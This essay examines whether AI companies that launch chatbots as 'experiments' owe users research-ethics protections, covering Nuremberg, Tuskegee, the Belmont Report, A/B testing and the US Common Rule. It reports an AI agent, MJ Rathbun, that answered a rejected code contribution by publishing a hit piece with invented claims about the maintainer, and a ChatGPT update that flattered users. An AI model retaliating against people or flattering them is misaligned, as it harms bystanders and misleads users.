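# Public AI launches as experiments and the ethics of research on users who have not consented

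## Research ethics, A/B tests and staged releases explained

Companies often release artificial intelligence (AI) systems to the public before they are finished, and learn from how people use them. Google did this with its chatbot Bard in March 2023, and *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) introduced it as "an early experiment". A university researcher who wanted to study how people use an untested system would normally have to submit the plan to an ethics committee, explain the risks to participants, get their consent, and stop if they came to harm. This section asks whether a company that calls its product an experiment owes the public the same protections. The question also applies to A/B tests, even when nobody calls them experiments. In these tests, which technology companies run constantly, different users see different versions of a product and the company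 compares what they do, usually without telling them.

This subject brings together the ethics of research on people, which doctors, lawyers and officials developed after a series of medical crimes and scandals, and the testing methods that internet companies developed much later for commercial reasons.

### Nuremberg, Tuskegee and Belmont

Modern research ethics is usually said to begin with the Nuremberg Code of August 1947. American judges formulated it at the Doctors' Trial, where 23 defendants, 20 of them physicians, were tried for murderous experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. *Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997) recounts that the defence lawyers replied that other countries had done similar things, and cited American malaria experiments on prisoners. The prosecution then had to say under what conditions risky experiments on human beings are permissible. Its main expert on the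 point, the physiologist Andrew Ivy, conceded under cross-examination that the United States had no written principles before December 1946, when the American Medical Association adopted some specifically for the trial.

The first of the Code's ten points calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and lists what the subject must know beforehand: the nature, duration and purpose of the experiment, its methods, the hazards to expect and the possible effects on health. Point nine lets subjects end their part in the experiment. Point ten requires the scientist in charge to be ready to stop the experiment at any stage if there is probable cause to believe that continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill a subject.

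Shuster argues that doctors' existing ethics did not suffice for research because they relied on patients trusting a physician to act in their interest. A physician doing research aims mainly to test a hypothesis by following a protocol, so the same trust may be misplaced. By 1997 no country had adopted the whole Code as law, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights had incorporated its consent requirement.

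The scandal that changed American rules was a US Public Health Service study in Alabama. In 1932 the agency began recording the natural course of syphilis in 600 Black men, 399 of whom had the disease. According to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the researchers did not obtain informed consent. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local term for several ailments, and gave them free medical examinations, meals and burial insurance. Penicillin was the treatment of choice by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it. The study ran until 1972, when the Associated Press reported on it and an advisory panel recommended ending it.

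Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which set up a national commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people. The commission's Belmont Report appeared in April 1979, and the US Department of Health and Human Services, HHS, still publishes the text. It rests on three principles:

- **Respect for persons.** Researchers should treat people as capable of deciding for themselves, and should protect those who are less able to, such as young children.
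- **Beneficence.** Researchers should do no harm, and should make the possible benefits as large and the possible harms as small as they can. The commission saw the difficulty: finding out what is harmful may itself mean exposing people to risk.
- **Justice.** The burdens and benefits of research should fall fairly. The report's own example is Tuskegee, where poor rural Black men bore the whole burden of studying a disease that was by no means confined to them.

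These principles still underlie the department's regulations. In 1991, 14 other federal departments and agencies joined HHS in adopting uniform rules, now called the Common Rule, according to HHS's *Belmont Report*, an archived page on the report's history.

### Review, consent and the power to stop

One of the three practical protections to come out of this history is prior review, in which a committee with no stake in the study looks at the plan before the study begins and can refuse it. In the United States such a committee is called an institutional review board, or IRB, but this report uses "review board" for all of them. Trott writes in *Informed consent is central to research ethics* that the board, not the researcher, decides whether a study is low in risk, which matters a good deal for companies.

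Informed consent is voluntary agreement to take part, given by someone who knows the purpose, the risks and the alternatives. The Belmont Report divides it into information, comprehension and voluntariness, so a document that includes every fact still fails if nobody can understand it. The report tentatively suggests basing how much to disclose on what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know. This person knows that the procedure is not necessary for their care, and so may want to hear more about its risks than a patient would.

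Some studies would not work if the subjects knew everything about them. The report allows researchers to withold information only if this is truly necessary to the study's goals, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to tell the subjects afterwards where appropriate. It also warns researchers to distinguish between disclosure that would ruin the study and disclosure that would merely inconvenience them. A company that tells nobody about a test never has to explain which of these was its reason for not disclosing it.

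The remaining protection is harm monitoring, which means watching for injury while the study runs, with someone in a position to halt it. The Belmont Report gives this no separate heading, and the plainest early statement is still point ten of the Nuremberg Code. Tuskegee shows why harm monitoring needs to be separate from the other two protections. No good treatment existed when the study began, but penicillin arrived about a decade later, and from then on the right decision was to stop the study and treat the men. Even careful approval at the outset could not have replaced that later decision.

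### How an A/B test works

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns each user one of two or more versions of a product and compares how the groups behave. Kohavi, Tang and Xu, whose handbook is a standard reference on the subject, list other names for it, including split tests, bucket tests and flights. The existing version is called the control, and the changed version is called the treatment. Each user normally sees the same version on every visit.

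Researchers assign users at random to separate cause from coincidence. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, give an example from Microsoft Office 365, whose users are less likely to cancel if they have seen more error messages and crashes. This is because heavy users run into more errors and also cancel less, not because errors make people loyal. Random assignment puts heavy and light users in both groups in about equal proportion, so any remaining difference in behaviour comes from the version or from luck. Researchers then use statistics to estimate how much of the difference luck could explain.

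Suppose a company shows version A of a page to 10,000 users and version B to another 10,000. Of the first group 300 people click a button, or 3.0%, and of the second 360, or 3.6%. The difference is 0.6 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference would bounce around by chance if the company repeated the test, is

√(0.030 × 0.970 / 10,000 + 0.036 × 0.964 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0025,

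or about 0.25 points. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a z-score of about 2.4. If the two versions really performed alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, fewer than 2 times in 100. The usual threshold is 5 in 100, so the company would call the result statistically significant. The plausible range for the true difference is still wide, from about 0.1 to 1.1 points.

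So the company has good evidence that version B causes more people to click, but it has not learned why, or whether those people were glad they did. A test covers only what the company chose to measure, and the measure may serve the company more than the user. Kohavi and Longbotham describe a test at Microsoft's search engine Bing that added links to advertisements. Revenue rose, but pages loaded more slowly and measures of user engagement fell. Microsoft noticed because it was tracking those measures too, and it offset the damage by showing fewer advertisements.

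Each user in the worked example sees one page and is not told that another version exists. When a test does become public, it may be by accident. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, changed its pricing page to show that its coding tool was no longer included in the $20-a-month plan, only in plans costing at least $100 a month. Willison (2026), in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, found no announcement. After an outcry, an Anthropic executive said on Twitter that this was a test on about 2% of new sign-ups, and later that the company had changed the public page by mistake. Anthropic restored the page within hours, though the test seems to have continued.

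Tests of this kind are routine. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft each run more than 20,000 a year, and that someone visiting Google, Bing or LinkedIn is in tens of them at once. The tests overlap because companies never have enough users to give each test its own. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users, so reliably detecting a 0.3-point difference in the example would take roughly 40,000 people in each group. If every test required a consent form, as in medical research, users would face dozens of forms per visit.

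The companies can reply, with some force, to the charge that they are using people as guinea pigs by pointing out that most new ideas fail. About two-thirds of the ideas tested at the three companies did not improve what they were meant to improve, and for search engines the failure rate was 80–90%. A company that releases an untested idea to everyone therefore exposes more people than a test would to a change that probably does them no good. This is a good reason to test, but it does not justify keeping quiet about the test or making the company the only judge of the risks.

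### Staged release

In a staged release, a company opens a system to successively larger groups and decides between stages whether to continue. The groups need not be random. Bard, for example, went first to people in the United States and Britain who signed up. A staged release can also double as an A/B test. At the companies that Kohavi and colleagues describe, a change might go to 1% of users, then 5%, then 10%, while software recalculates the key measures as often as every 15 minutes. If a measure falls past a set limit, the software automatically withdraws the change. If nothing has gone wrong after several hours, it extends the change to more users.

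A staged release monitors for harm and can be stopped faster than any medical trial could be. Its weakness is in what counts as harm. Crashes and drops in revenue show up within the hour, but bad advice that a user acts on next month does not, nor does an injury to someone who never opened the product.

### Testing, observing and launching

Critics of the industry often use the word "experiment" for several activities. In *A Human Rights Framework for AI Research Worthy of Public Trust*, which the magazine Issues in Science and Technology published in 2024, Mary Gray argues that many popular AI tools involve social experiments on people who have not agreed to take part, and that users seldom get a say in being analysed or manipulated. The complaint is fair, but being analysed, being manipulated and using a product whose effects nobody yet knows are three different things.

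In a randomized test, the company deliberately treats people differently to compare them. Examples include Anthropic's price test and the study in which Facebook and Cornell University researchers altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people. The natural objections are that the company manipulated someone or gave one group a worse deal than another.

Observational studies examine records of how people use a product without changing the product. Anthropic did this when it analysed about 400,000 sessions of its coding tool, from about 235,000 people, to see how they worked with it. The worry with such studies is mostly about privacy, and it is serious. In 2006 the internet company AOL released 20 million search queries with the names removed. According to Issues in Science and Technology, two reporters identified one of the people behind the queries within a few days.

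A launch gives the new product to everyone, or to everyone who wants it. There may be no comparison group, so the company may struggle to tell what the product caused. Millions of people may also be exposed to its faults.

One product can go through all of this in a few weeks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the model behind ChatGPT that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI first ran an A/B test on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some of its expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update to everyone on 24 and 25 April 2025, without proactively announcing it. Over the next two days it watched usage and feedback, and on 28 April it began returning all users to the old version. Most of the people who used the flattering model got it through the launch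 rather than the smaller randomized test.

How scientific an activity looks is therefore a poor guide to its danger. Comparing two button colours is a true experiment, but it could hardly harm anyone. The Tuskegee study was designed as an observational study of untreated syphilis, yet the researchers harmed the men by deceiving them and withholding a cure.

The Belmont Report defines research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalizable knowledge, meaning knowledge that holds beyond the case at hand. Practice, by contrast, aims solely at the well-being of a particular patient or client. A procedure is not research just because it is new or untested, but the report says that radically new procedures should be formally studied at an early stage to find out whether they are safe and effective. A commercial AI launch fits neither definition well, since the company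 is rarely acting solely for the good of each user and may have no hypothesis to test. The commission that wrote the report had medicine in mind. In a footnote to its discussion of research and practice, it said that social experimentation might raise substantially different problems, so it declined to make policy on the subject and left it to a successor body.

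## What calling an AI launch an experiment does

When AI companies first opened their chatbots to the public, they used the language of research. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview", and Google opened Bard as an experiment less than four months later. These labels served several purposes for both users and the companies, but it is less clear whether they committed the companies to anything.

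### How OpenAI and Google introduced their chatbots

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it was releasing ChatGPT to get feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. It acknowledged that the model sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, changed its answer when a user rephrased the question, guessed at the meaning of vague requests instead of asking, and followed harmful instructions. OpenAI also expected its content filter to miss some unsafe material. The company wanted to hear about problems it did not know of, and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits.

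Users saw a shorter version on the opening screen. As transcribed on Scrapbox's *ChatGPT* page, it begins with the words "free research preview" and describes OpenAI's goal as getting outside feedback to improve its systems and make them safer. OpenAI also told users there that AI trainers might review their conversations.

OpenAI's staff seem to have expected a small launch. According to a report that Willison (2023) quoted, some of them bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise that it had launched. Medical researchers decide in advance roughly how many people a trial will enrol and when it will end, but OpenAI's post set no limit on users and no end date for the preview.

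Google moved more cautiously. It first gave Bard to hand-picked "trusted testers", and when it opened a waitlist it capped the number of exchanges in a conversation. *Google just opened up a waitlist for its 'Bard' chatbot* (Liedtke, 2023) gives a commercial reason for this caution: Google had a dominant search business to protect. Bard had already given a wrong answer in a presentation, which contributed to a one-day fall of nearly 8% in the parent company's shares. In the launch announcement, Hsiao and Collins deliberately included an example of Bard getting a houseplant's scientific name wrong, and pointed users to a button for checking answers in Google Search. OSNews, quoting Ars Technica, described a bright blue "Experiment" label on the logo. A reviewer at Android Authority found many more warnings on Bard than on ChatGPT or Microsoft's Bing Chat.

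The label lasted less than eleven months. On 8 February 2024 Google renamed the chatbot Gemini, and 9to5Google's *Google renames Bard to Gemini, launches paid 'Gemini Advanced' with Ultra 1.0* noted that the "Experiment" label had gone from the website. That day Google also began selling access to a more capable model for $19.99 a month. The free version kept running on Gemini Pro 1.0, so its users went from an experiment to a product without a change in the underlying model. Android Central's *Google rebrands Bard as Gemini, and it finally knows where it's going* (2024) treated the rebrand as a sign that the chatbot was ready for "prime time", and noted that Google no longer called it an experiment.

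### The labels in 2026

Google still uses the word "experiment", though for newer and smaller projects. Google Labs' *The home for AI experiments at Google* lists Project Mariner, a "research prototype" of an agent for web browsers, and Food Mood, which invents fusion recipes. Visitors can't tell from the shared label which of the two could do more harm.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the labels also have a contractual meaning. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, set the same conditions for anything offered on an "alpha, preview, early access, or beta" basis. OpenAI provides these services "as-is" for testing and evaluation. It does not promise that they will work without errors or keep users' content safe, and it disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows. It also withholds indemnities (promises to cover someone else's legal losses), although it normally indemnifies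 business customers against claims that the output infringes intellectual property. The beta clause also applies to ordinary ChatGPT users, because the service terms are part of OpenAI's consumer agreement.

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which are for commercial customers, cover services in "pre-release, beta, preview or similar trial form". Anthropic warns that these services may not be suitable for production use, and limits its liability to $1,000 or the customer's fees for the previous 12 months, whichever is less. A business that had paid $1 million in that period could therefore recover at most $1,000.

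Labels such as "beta" matter less to consumers than they seem to. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, a summary of Anthropic's consumer terms, finds that ordinary users get no warranty except where the law requires one. Dropping the word "beta" would therefore give them few new grounds to sue.

An older version of OpenAI's *Service Terms* added that the company might use content from beta services to improve its services. The beta clause of November 2026 omits that sentence, but OpenAI may still learn from such use, since other documents, including its privacy policy, govern what it does with users' data. Neither company's beta clause commits it to watch for harm, publish what it learns or end the trial by a particular date. The clauses are contract terms for unfinished software and contain almost nothing a review board would look for in a research plan.

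### Five jobs for one label

The launch wording, together with OpenAI's later terms, shows five separate uses of the label.

| Use | Google, for Bard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of errors | Bard may show "inaccurate or offensive information" | ChatGPT may give "incorrect or misleading information" |
| Lowering expectations | "early experiment" | "research preview", "not intended to give advice" |
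| Inviting feedback | The next step is to "get feedback from more people" | "We'd love your feedback!" |
| Limiting liability | Output "doesn't represent Google's views" | Beta services come "as-is" (2026 terms) |
| Claiming permission to learn by releasing | "We'll learn alongside you as we go" | Feedback on "issues that we are not already aware of" |

Warnings help users who read them, but they help the company more by lowering expectations. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *OpenAI Your Systems Are Failing, Nothing Is Working! Please Respond*, someone answered a complaint about failures by pasting in the beta clause. The complaint may have been accurate, but the label had made a broken service something the customer should have expected.

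Google's statement about its views is a looser disclaimer than OpenAI's. It distances the company from Bard's output, but it is not a contract term and does not limit damages.

Inviting feedback is mostly harmless. But OpenAI was particularly interested in harmful outputs that arise in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", meaning when people are not trying to break the system. It could get such reports only if ordinary users encountered the harm first. Voluntary reports are also likely to miss some harms, because someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to report it.

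The last row of the table is the one that matters morally. A company that releases a system partly to discover its unknown risks is using what it will learn as a reason to expose people to those risks. OpenAI called this iterative deployment and has a serious argument for it, but researchers justify their studies in the same way, and they have to convince someone else that the justification is good enough.

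### The "social experiment" of MJ Rathbun

In February 2026 an anonymous individual used similar language about an AI agent that had already hurt someone. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer who helps decide which proposed changes to accept into matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python with about 130 million downloads a month. Because AI tools had brought a surge of poor contributions, matplotlib required a human who understood the change to be involved in any new code. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes how an account that was evidently an AI agent proposed a small speed improvement in response to a "Good first issue", a task meant for beginners. Shambaugh closed the proposal.

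The agent, named MJ Rathbun, then looked through Shambaugh's past work and personal information and published a blog post attacking him. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. It later posted an apology but kept proposing code changes to other projects. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no company could simply switch it off. Shambaugh publicly asked whoever had deployed the agent to contact him, anonymously if they preferred, and suggested that anyone unsure whether it was theirs should check.

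Nobody came forward at first. In a second post, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally when people had followed a link straight to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh, and admitted that AI had fabricated them.

The operator made contact in mid-February, still anonymous, and said the aim had been to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. "I kind of framed this internally as a kind of social experiment," the operator wrote in a statement that Shambaugh reproduced. The operator had supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and after the backlash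 told the agent only that it "should act more professional".

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had been posing as an AI. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right, though it contained no instruction to harm anyone.

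As a precaution, the operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the operator's personal data but did nothing for the maintainers who had to deal with the agent. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing, which made it harder for anyone else to notice trouble. The agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh suspects that the operator was too interested in how the experiment would turn out to stop it. Point ten of the Nuremberg Code exists because the person running an experiment may be reluctant to end it, although the injuries it concerns are much graver.

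Shambaugh heard the label only afterwards, so it gave him no warning. It served as part of an excuse. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

Contract terms would not have filled the gap. OpenAI's current terms make users responsible for what the company's agents do on their behalf, and require oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. The rule is sensible, and this operator would have broken it, but it is part of an agreement between a company and its customer. Shambaugh was a bystander who had agreed to nothing, and for days he did not know whom to complain to.

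### Do the words create duties?

One view is that if a company justifies a launch as an experiment, it takes on a researcher's obligations. People normally expect sellers to fix serious known faults before selling a product. Researchers are allowed to expose volunteers to something unproven because others stand to learn from it, and in return they submit to review, get consent and plan for when to stop. OpenAI and Google gave learning as a reason for releasing systems with known faults. It seems unfair for them to use the researcher's justification but ignore its conditions.

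This works only if the company uses "experiment" as a researcher would, but the word also commonly means trying something to see what happens. Google presumably meant only that when it called its recipe generator an experiment. A more damaging objection, and reason enough to reject the theory, is that a company could escape its duties by dropping the word. If the label had been the source of Google's duties to Bard's users, those duties would have ended when Google dropped it on 8 February 2024, even though people using the free version faced much the same risks as the day before.

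Calling a launch an experiment can still create a duty, much as a promise does. OpenAI told users that it wanted their feedback to make its systems safer, so a user who reports a dangerous answer can fairly expect the company to have some way of spotting serious reports and acting on them. OpenAI also admitted that there might be novel risks when it announced that it was looking for them, so it could hardly say later that it had no reason to expect any. Taking the label off a website doesn't cancel that admission, or the promise to people who have already acted on it.

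### Duties that follow the risk

An alternative is to ignore the label and look at how much harm a system could do and how little anyone knows about it. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues along these lines in *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, a 2023 article in The Hill about the phrase "gradual iterative deployment". He imagines a drug company announcing that it will deal with a drug's known safety problems by releasing it gradually. Nobody would take this seriously, because drug companies must first show in trials on consenting volunteers that a drug is safe and effective. Mizrahi would require the same of AI companies, whatever they call their releases.

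The Rathbun case supports the general point, since Shambaugh would have been no better off if the operator had called the agent a hobby or a product. The approach also gives a sensible answer about Food Mood, which Google can call an experiment without needing a committee to review it.

Its difficulty is that somebody has to judge the risk, and at launch the company knows the most about the system and has the strongest reason to judge the risk low. OpenAI's staff could not even predict the number of users to within a factor of ten. Anyone can at least check whether a label is there. Mizrahi's comparison with drugs does not solve this problem. A drug has a stated use, so a trial can measure whether it works and what side effects it has. People use a chatbot for almost anything, and a few thousand volunteers would not try everything that millions of users will.

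This is a reason to look for better public signs of risk than the word "experiment", such as roughly how many people use a system or whether it can publish without a person's approval. Outsiders can often find these out. Either would have been a better guide to the danger of MJ Rathbun or ChatGPT than the labels people gave them, and a company cannot change these facts by relabeling its product.

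The "experiment" label can reduce the risk to users, because someone who has read that Bard makes mistakes may check an answer before acting on it. It does not reduce the risk to people like Shambaugh, who never see it.

### Should critics leave the warning alone?

Defenders of the label can argue that Bard's users were better off with the blue label. If critics treat "experiment" as an admission that creates new obligations, company lawyers will delete the word, and users will have the same product with less warning. Google's chatbot carried more warnings than its rivals in 2023, and it would have been perverse to hold Google to a stricter standard than Microsoft for that reason.

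In Psychiatric Times' *A Not So Happy Third Birthday for ChatGPT* (2025), the psychiatrist Frances and the computer scientist Pennington call OpenAI's talk of a "research preview" deceptive and the early release "a brilliant marketing strategy". The betting pool is evidence against deception, since it suggests that at least some people at OpenAI expected a small release, and the faults that OpenAI listed were real. Frances and Pennington have a stronger case that the launch was premature, because that does not depend on what anyone intended. By their figures, ChatGPT had 100 million users after two months, and a warning written for a low-key preview, even a sincere one, was not much of a safety measure for that many people.

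Critics may also have little influence over these labels. Google removed "Experiment" on the day it began charging for a better version, which looks like a commercial decision. OpenAI and Anthropic have a reason to keep "beta" and "preview" despite complaints, because their contracts give them extra protection when they use those words.

The worry about rewarding silence is still a good one, but it applies much more to duties based on the label "experiment" than to duties based on risk. If a company owes the same safeguards whatever it calls its product, it cannot avoid them by dropping the word, and keeping it adds no heavy burden. Critics could then ask for more testing or closer monitoring of a risky launch without discouraging companies from being honest, and the company could count its warning as one of its precautions, though not as a replacement for the others.

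## When the law treats a test or launch as research

Basing a company's duties on risk is harder because the law mostly uses other criteria. In the United States, whether a study needs a review board and informed consent depends mainly on its purpose and who pays for it. In the European Union, it depends on what an AI system is for and whether the company has put it on the market yet. Companies can therefore run some risky tests that neither set of rules covers, while a university researcher may need a committee's permission for a study that could hardly upset anyone.

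### The Common Rule, one condition at a time

The Common Rule is the US federal regulation on research with human subjects. Most institutions have had to follow the current version since January 2019. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2026), in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, still listed the same sections in June 2026.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) applies only to research, which it defines as a systematic investigation, including testing and evaluation, "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Because the definition depends on the design, a study can be research even if it finds nothing and nobody publishes it. An activity that fits the definition is research even when it belongs to a programme that nobody thinks of as research. OpenAI therefore could not have changed whether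 the rule covered ChatGPT by calling it a "research preview" or a product.

The regulation does not define "generalizable knowledge", and hospitals have long struggled with the term. A hospital that tries out handwashing reminders to improve its own wards is usually not doing research, but it is doing research if it sets out to show other hospitals that reminders work. Most A/B tests resemble the first case, since the company wants to learn what works on its own site, such as which checkout page sells more. Companies do learn general lessons from their tests, such as the finding by Kohavi and colleagues that about two-thirds of ideas fail, but they did not run the individual tests for that purpose. A later study of the results would be separate research.

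The research must also involve a human subject. A living person becomes one when an investigator gets information about them through "intervention or interaction" and studies it. Interventions include "manipulations of the subject or the subject's environment", which describes an A/B test well, and users in such a test are still human subjects if the company deletes their names. A person also becomes a subject when an investigator uses their private information and can readily identify them from it. If a company studies old chat logs, for example, deleting names can mean that the users no longer count as human subjects.

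People are research subjects only if someone is studying them, no matter how badly a system treats them. An AI agent attacked the software maintainer Scott Shambaugh on its blog, but he would probably not have been a subject, because the operator was studying the agent rather than him.

### Why most company tests fall outside

Most company testing does not meet the next condition, which is that the Common Rule must cover the research. The rule applies to research "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation by any Federal department or agency", and only if the agency has formally adopted it. Agencies adopt it one at a time, and in October 2024 the federal volunteering agency, AmeriCorps, was still adding the text to its own regulations (AmeriCorps, 2024).

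Companies fall outside the rule because they pay for their own tests, not because they are businesses. The regulation's definition of an institution includes "any public or private entity". If the National Science Foundation gave Google a grant to study how people argue with chatbots, Google would have to promise in writing to follow the rule for that study, and a review board would have to approve the study before it started, unless it was exempt. The grant would not bring Google's other 20,000 or so tests a year under the rule.

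An organisation can also commit itself to reviewing its research on people. Many universities review all such research, regardless of funding, and a technology company could make the same commitment. The words "otherwise subject to regulation" would also let an agency apply the rule to private research that it regulates, but no agency has done this for ordinary online products.

### Exemptions and waivers

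The rule exempts eight categories of research from most of its requirements, and several would suit a technology company. Surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour are often exempt. So are studies of existing records, if the investigator keeps them in a form that does not readily identify anyone, and neither contacts the people concerned nor tries to identify them. The exemption for "consumer acceptance studies" applies only to food.

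The exemption closest to A/B testing is for "benign behavioral interventions". These must be brief, harmless and painless, and the investigator must have no reason to think the subjects will find them offensive or embarrassing. The subjects must be adults who agree beforehand to take part. If the investigator plans to mislead them about the study, they must also agree beforehand to be misled.

In advice published by HHS (2017), a federal committee gives examples of what this exemption covers. Researchers who change the timing of a pedestrian crossing and film how people react do not qualify unless the pedestrians agreed in advance. Researchers who have students browse a social media site and then time them on an unsolvable word puzzle do qualify, if the students agreed to take part and the data are anonymous. The committee takes "brief" to mean a few hours at most, all on one day. It does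 not insist on a full consent form, and thinks it may be enough to tell people that a computer task will collect research data before they choose to do it. A company would therefore have to tell users in advance, but a short notice could be enough.

Research that is not exempt requires informed consent unless a review board waives it. For most studies, the board must find that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
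- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
- if they use identifiable information, they could not practicably use it in a less identifiable form;
- the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare; and
- the researchers will tell the subjects more afterwards, where this is appropriate.

Minimal risk means that the likely harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), the advisory committee SACHRP expects that AI research using people's existing data would probably count as minimal risk, because collecting and using data is now part of daily life. That may be a fair reading of the regulation, but it means that companies can make a practice count as less risky in law by making it widespread.

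A consent form also may not include wording that makes subjects give up their legal rights, or appear to, or that releases anyone running the study from liability for negligence. The beta clauses of OpenAI and Anthropic, with their disclaimers and limits on damages, probably could not go into such a form.

### Four cases

The table shows how these conditions apply to four things a technology company might do at its own expense. The last two columns show what would happen if the Common Rule covered the company.

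| Case | Research? | Human subjects? | Covered? | Exempt? | Could a board waive consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button-colour test | Usually not | Yes, if it were research | No | Only if adult users agree first | Very likely |
| Feed test meant to alter mood | Yes | Yes | No, though a university partner may be | No | Open to dispute |
| A/B test of two chatbot versions | Only if it aims at wider lessons | Yes, if it were research | No | Not if it runs for weeks | Depends on the versions |
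| Public launch of a chatbot | In part | Yes, the users whose chats the company studies | No | Some later studies of records | Doubtful |

A company might test a red button against a blue one to sell more on its own site. If a psychologist ran the same test to find out whether red makes people impatient, it would be research. The psychologist's university would have to review it, and would almost certainly find that it was harmless and that asking thousands of visitors for consent was impracticable.

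The mood test is research because it aims at a conclusion about human emotions, not about one website. Facebook's study, in which university researchers took part, was research of this kind. Getting users to agree first might not be enough to make such a test exempt. The advisory committee decided that a simulated dating app that turned every student down was not benign, even though the students knew that the researchers were withholding something, because many would still feel shame and humiliation. A slightly gloomier feed is much milder, and a board might well consider it part of ordinary life online. But a small average effect can hide a large effect on someone who is already depressed, and a company that enrols users without asking them anything cannot keep that person out.

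The legal distinction between product testing and research looks strangest with chatbots. Suppose a company gives half its users a warmer chatbot for a month and counts how often they come back. Although the users' experience is the same either way, this is product testing if the company only wants to choose a version, and research if it also wants to find out whether warmth makes people depend on chatbots in general.

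A month is too long for the benign-intervention exemption, which would not cover users under 18 anyway. Whether a board could waive consent would depend on what the versions did. If a board had known how OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 would behave, it might not have classified the A/B test as minimal risk. At the time, though, the board would have seen only OpenAI's evidence, which was mostly encouraging.

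Under the Common Rule, a systematic investigation can count as research even without a control group. A company that releases a chatbot and studies what happens may therefore be doing research, even though a launch has no control group and is not an experiment in the scientific sense.

### Was ChatGPT an unreviewed experiment?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller made the boldest version of this argument in 2023, saying that OpenAI was running a massive behavioural experiment on more than 100 million people through ChatGPT and its new models, with no formal human-subjects oversight. An American academic would need a review board's approval to study as few as ten people. Miller argued that OpenAI was gathering personal data to create generalizable knowledge, in the form of model parameters and insights about machine learning and how people use it. If the company had ever taken federal research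 money, it might be breaking the Common Rule.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that determine how it responds, and training adjusts them. The case for treating them as generalizable knowledge is stronger than it sounds. If OpenAI trains a model on conversations from January, that training will change how the model answers strangers in June. What the model learned from the people who supplied the data carries over to people who did not, which is roughly what "generalizable" means.

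SACHRP's advice gives this some support. The committee agreed that collecting data to train or check an algorithm is not research, but only if the developer will use the algorithm on the original data and nowhere else. If the tool is meant for a wider population, SACHRP compares the work to developing a diagnostic test and thinks it should have the same degree of oversight.

But the comparison shows a problem with Miller's version. When researchers develop a blood test, the knowledge they produce is a finding, for example that the test detects nine cases in ten. The test kit is a product that embodies the finding. A chatbot's parameters are more like the kit, because nobody can read a conclusion about human behaviour from them. If producing parameters were enough to make a project research, every spam filter that learns from users' reports would be a research project with millions of human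 subjects. SACHRP may be willing to accept nearly that conclusion, but its opinion is only advice and does not change the regulation.

Miller's argument is stronger for the insights. OpenAI wanted to learn how ChatGPT failed in ordinary use, and some of those lessons would apply to other companies' chatbots. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI was evaluating its own product and that any wider lessons were a by-product. But the rule does not require generalizable knowledge to be the only aim, so part of the release was at least arguably research.

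The users whose conversations OpenAI studied could also count as human subjects. They had accounts, they often told the chatbot private things, and OpenAI warned them that its AI trainers might read what they wrote. They could count even if the company was studying ChatGPT and not the people using it. SACHRP considered a similar question, whether images of faces are really "about" the people in them, and did not think the regulation was meant to depend on the answer.

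Miller's suspicion that the launch of ChatGPT was illegal fails because the laws in question don't cover it. Federal funding brings only the funded research under the Common Rule, so a federal grant to OpenAI for another project would not have extended the rule to ChatGPT. Nothing suggests that a federal agency paid for the launch. Miller also wondered about HIPAA, the US health privacy law, but it generally binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, not the maker of a chatbot to which people volunteer their symptoms.

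On one reading of SACHRP, little would have been different if OpenAI had been a university. The committee thinks that much AI research is exempt, and that most of the rest would very likely qualify for a waiver of consent. But it was writing mainly about data already collected for another purpose. When collecting the data is part of the research, as with some health apps, it expects people to give voluntary and informed consent.

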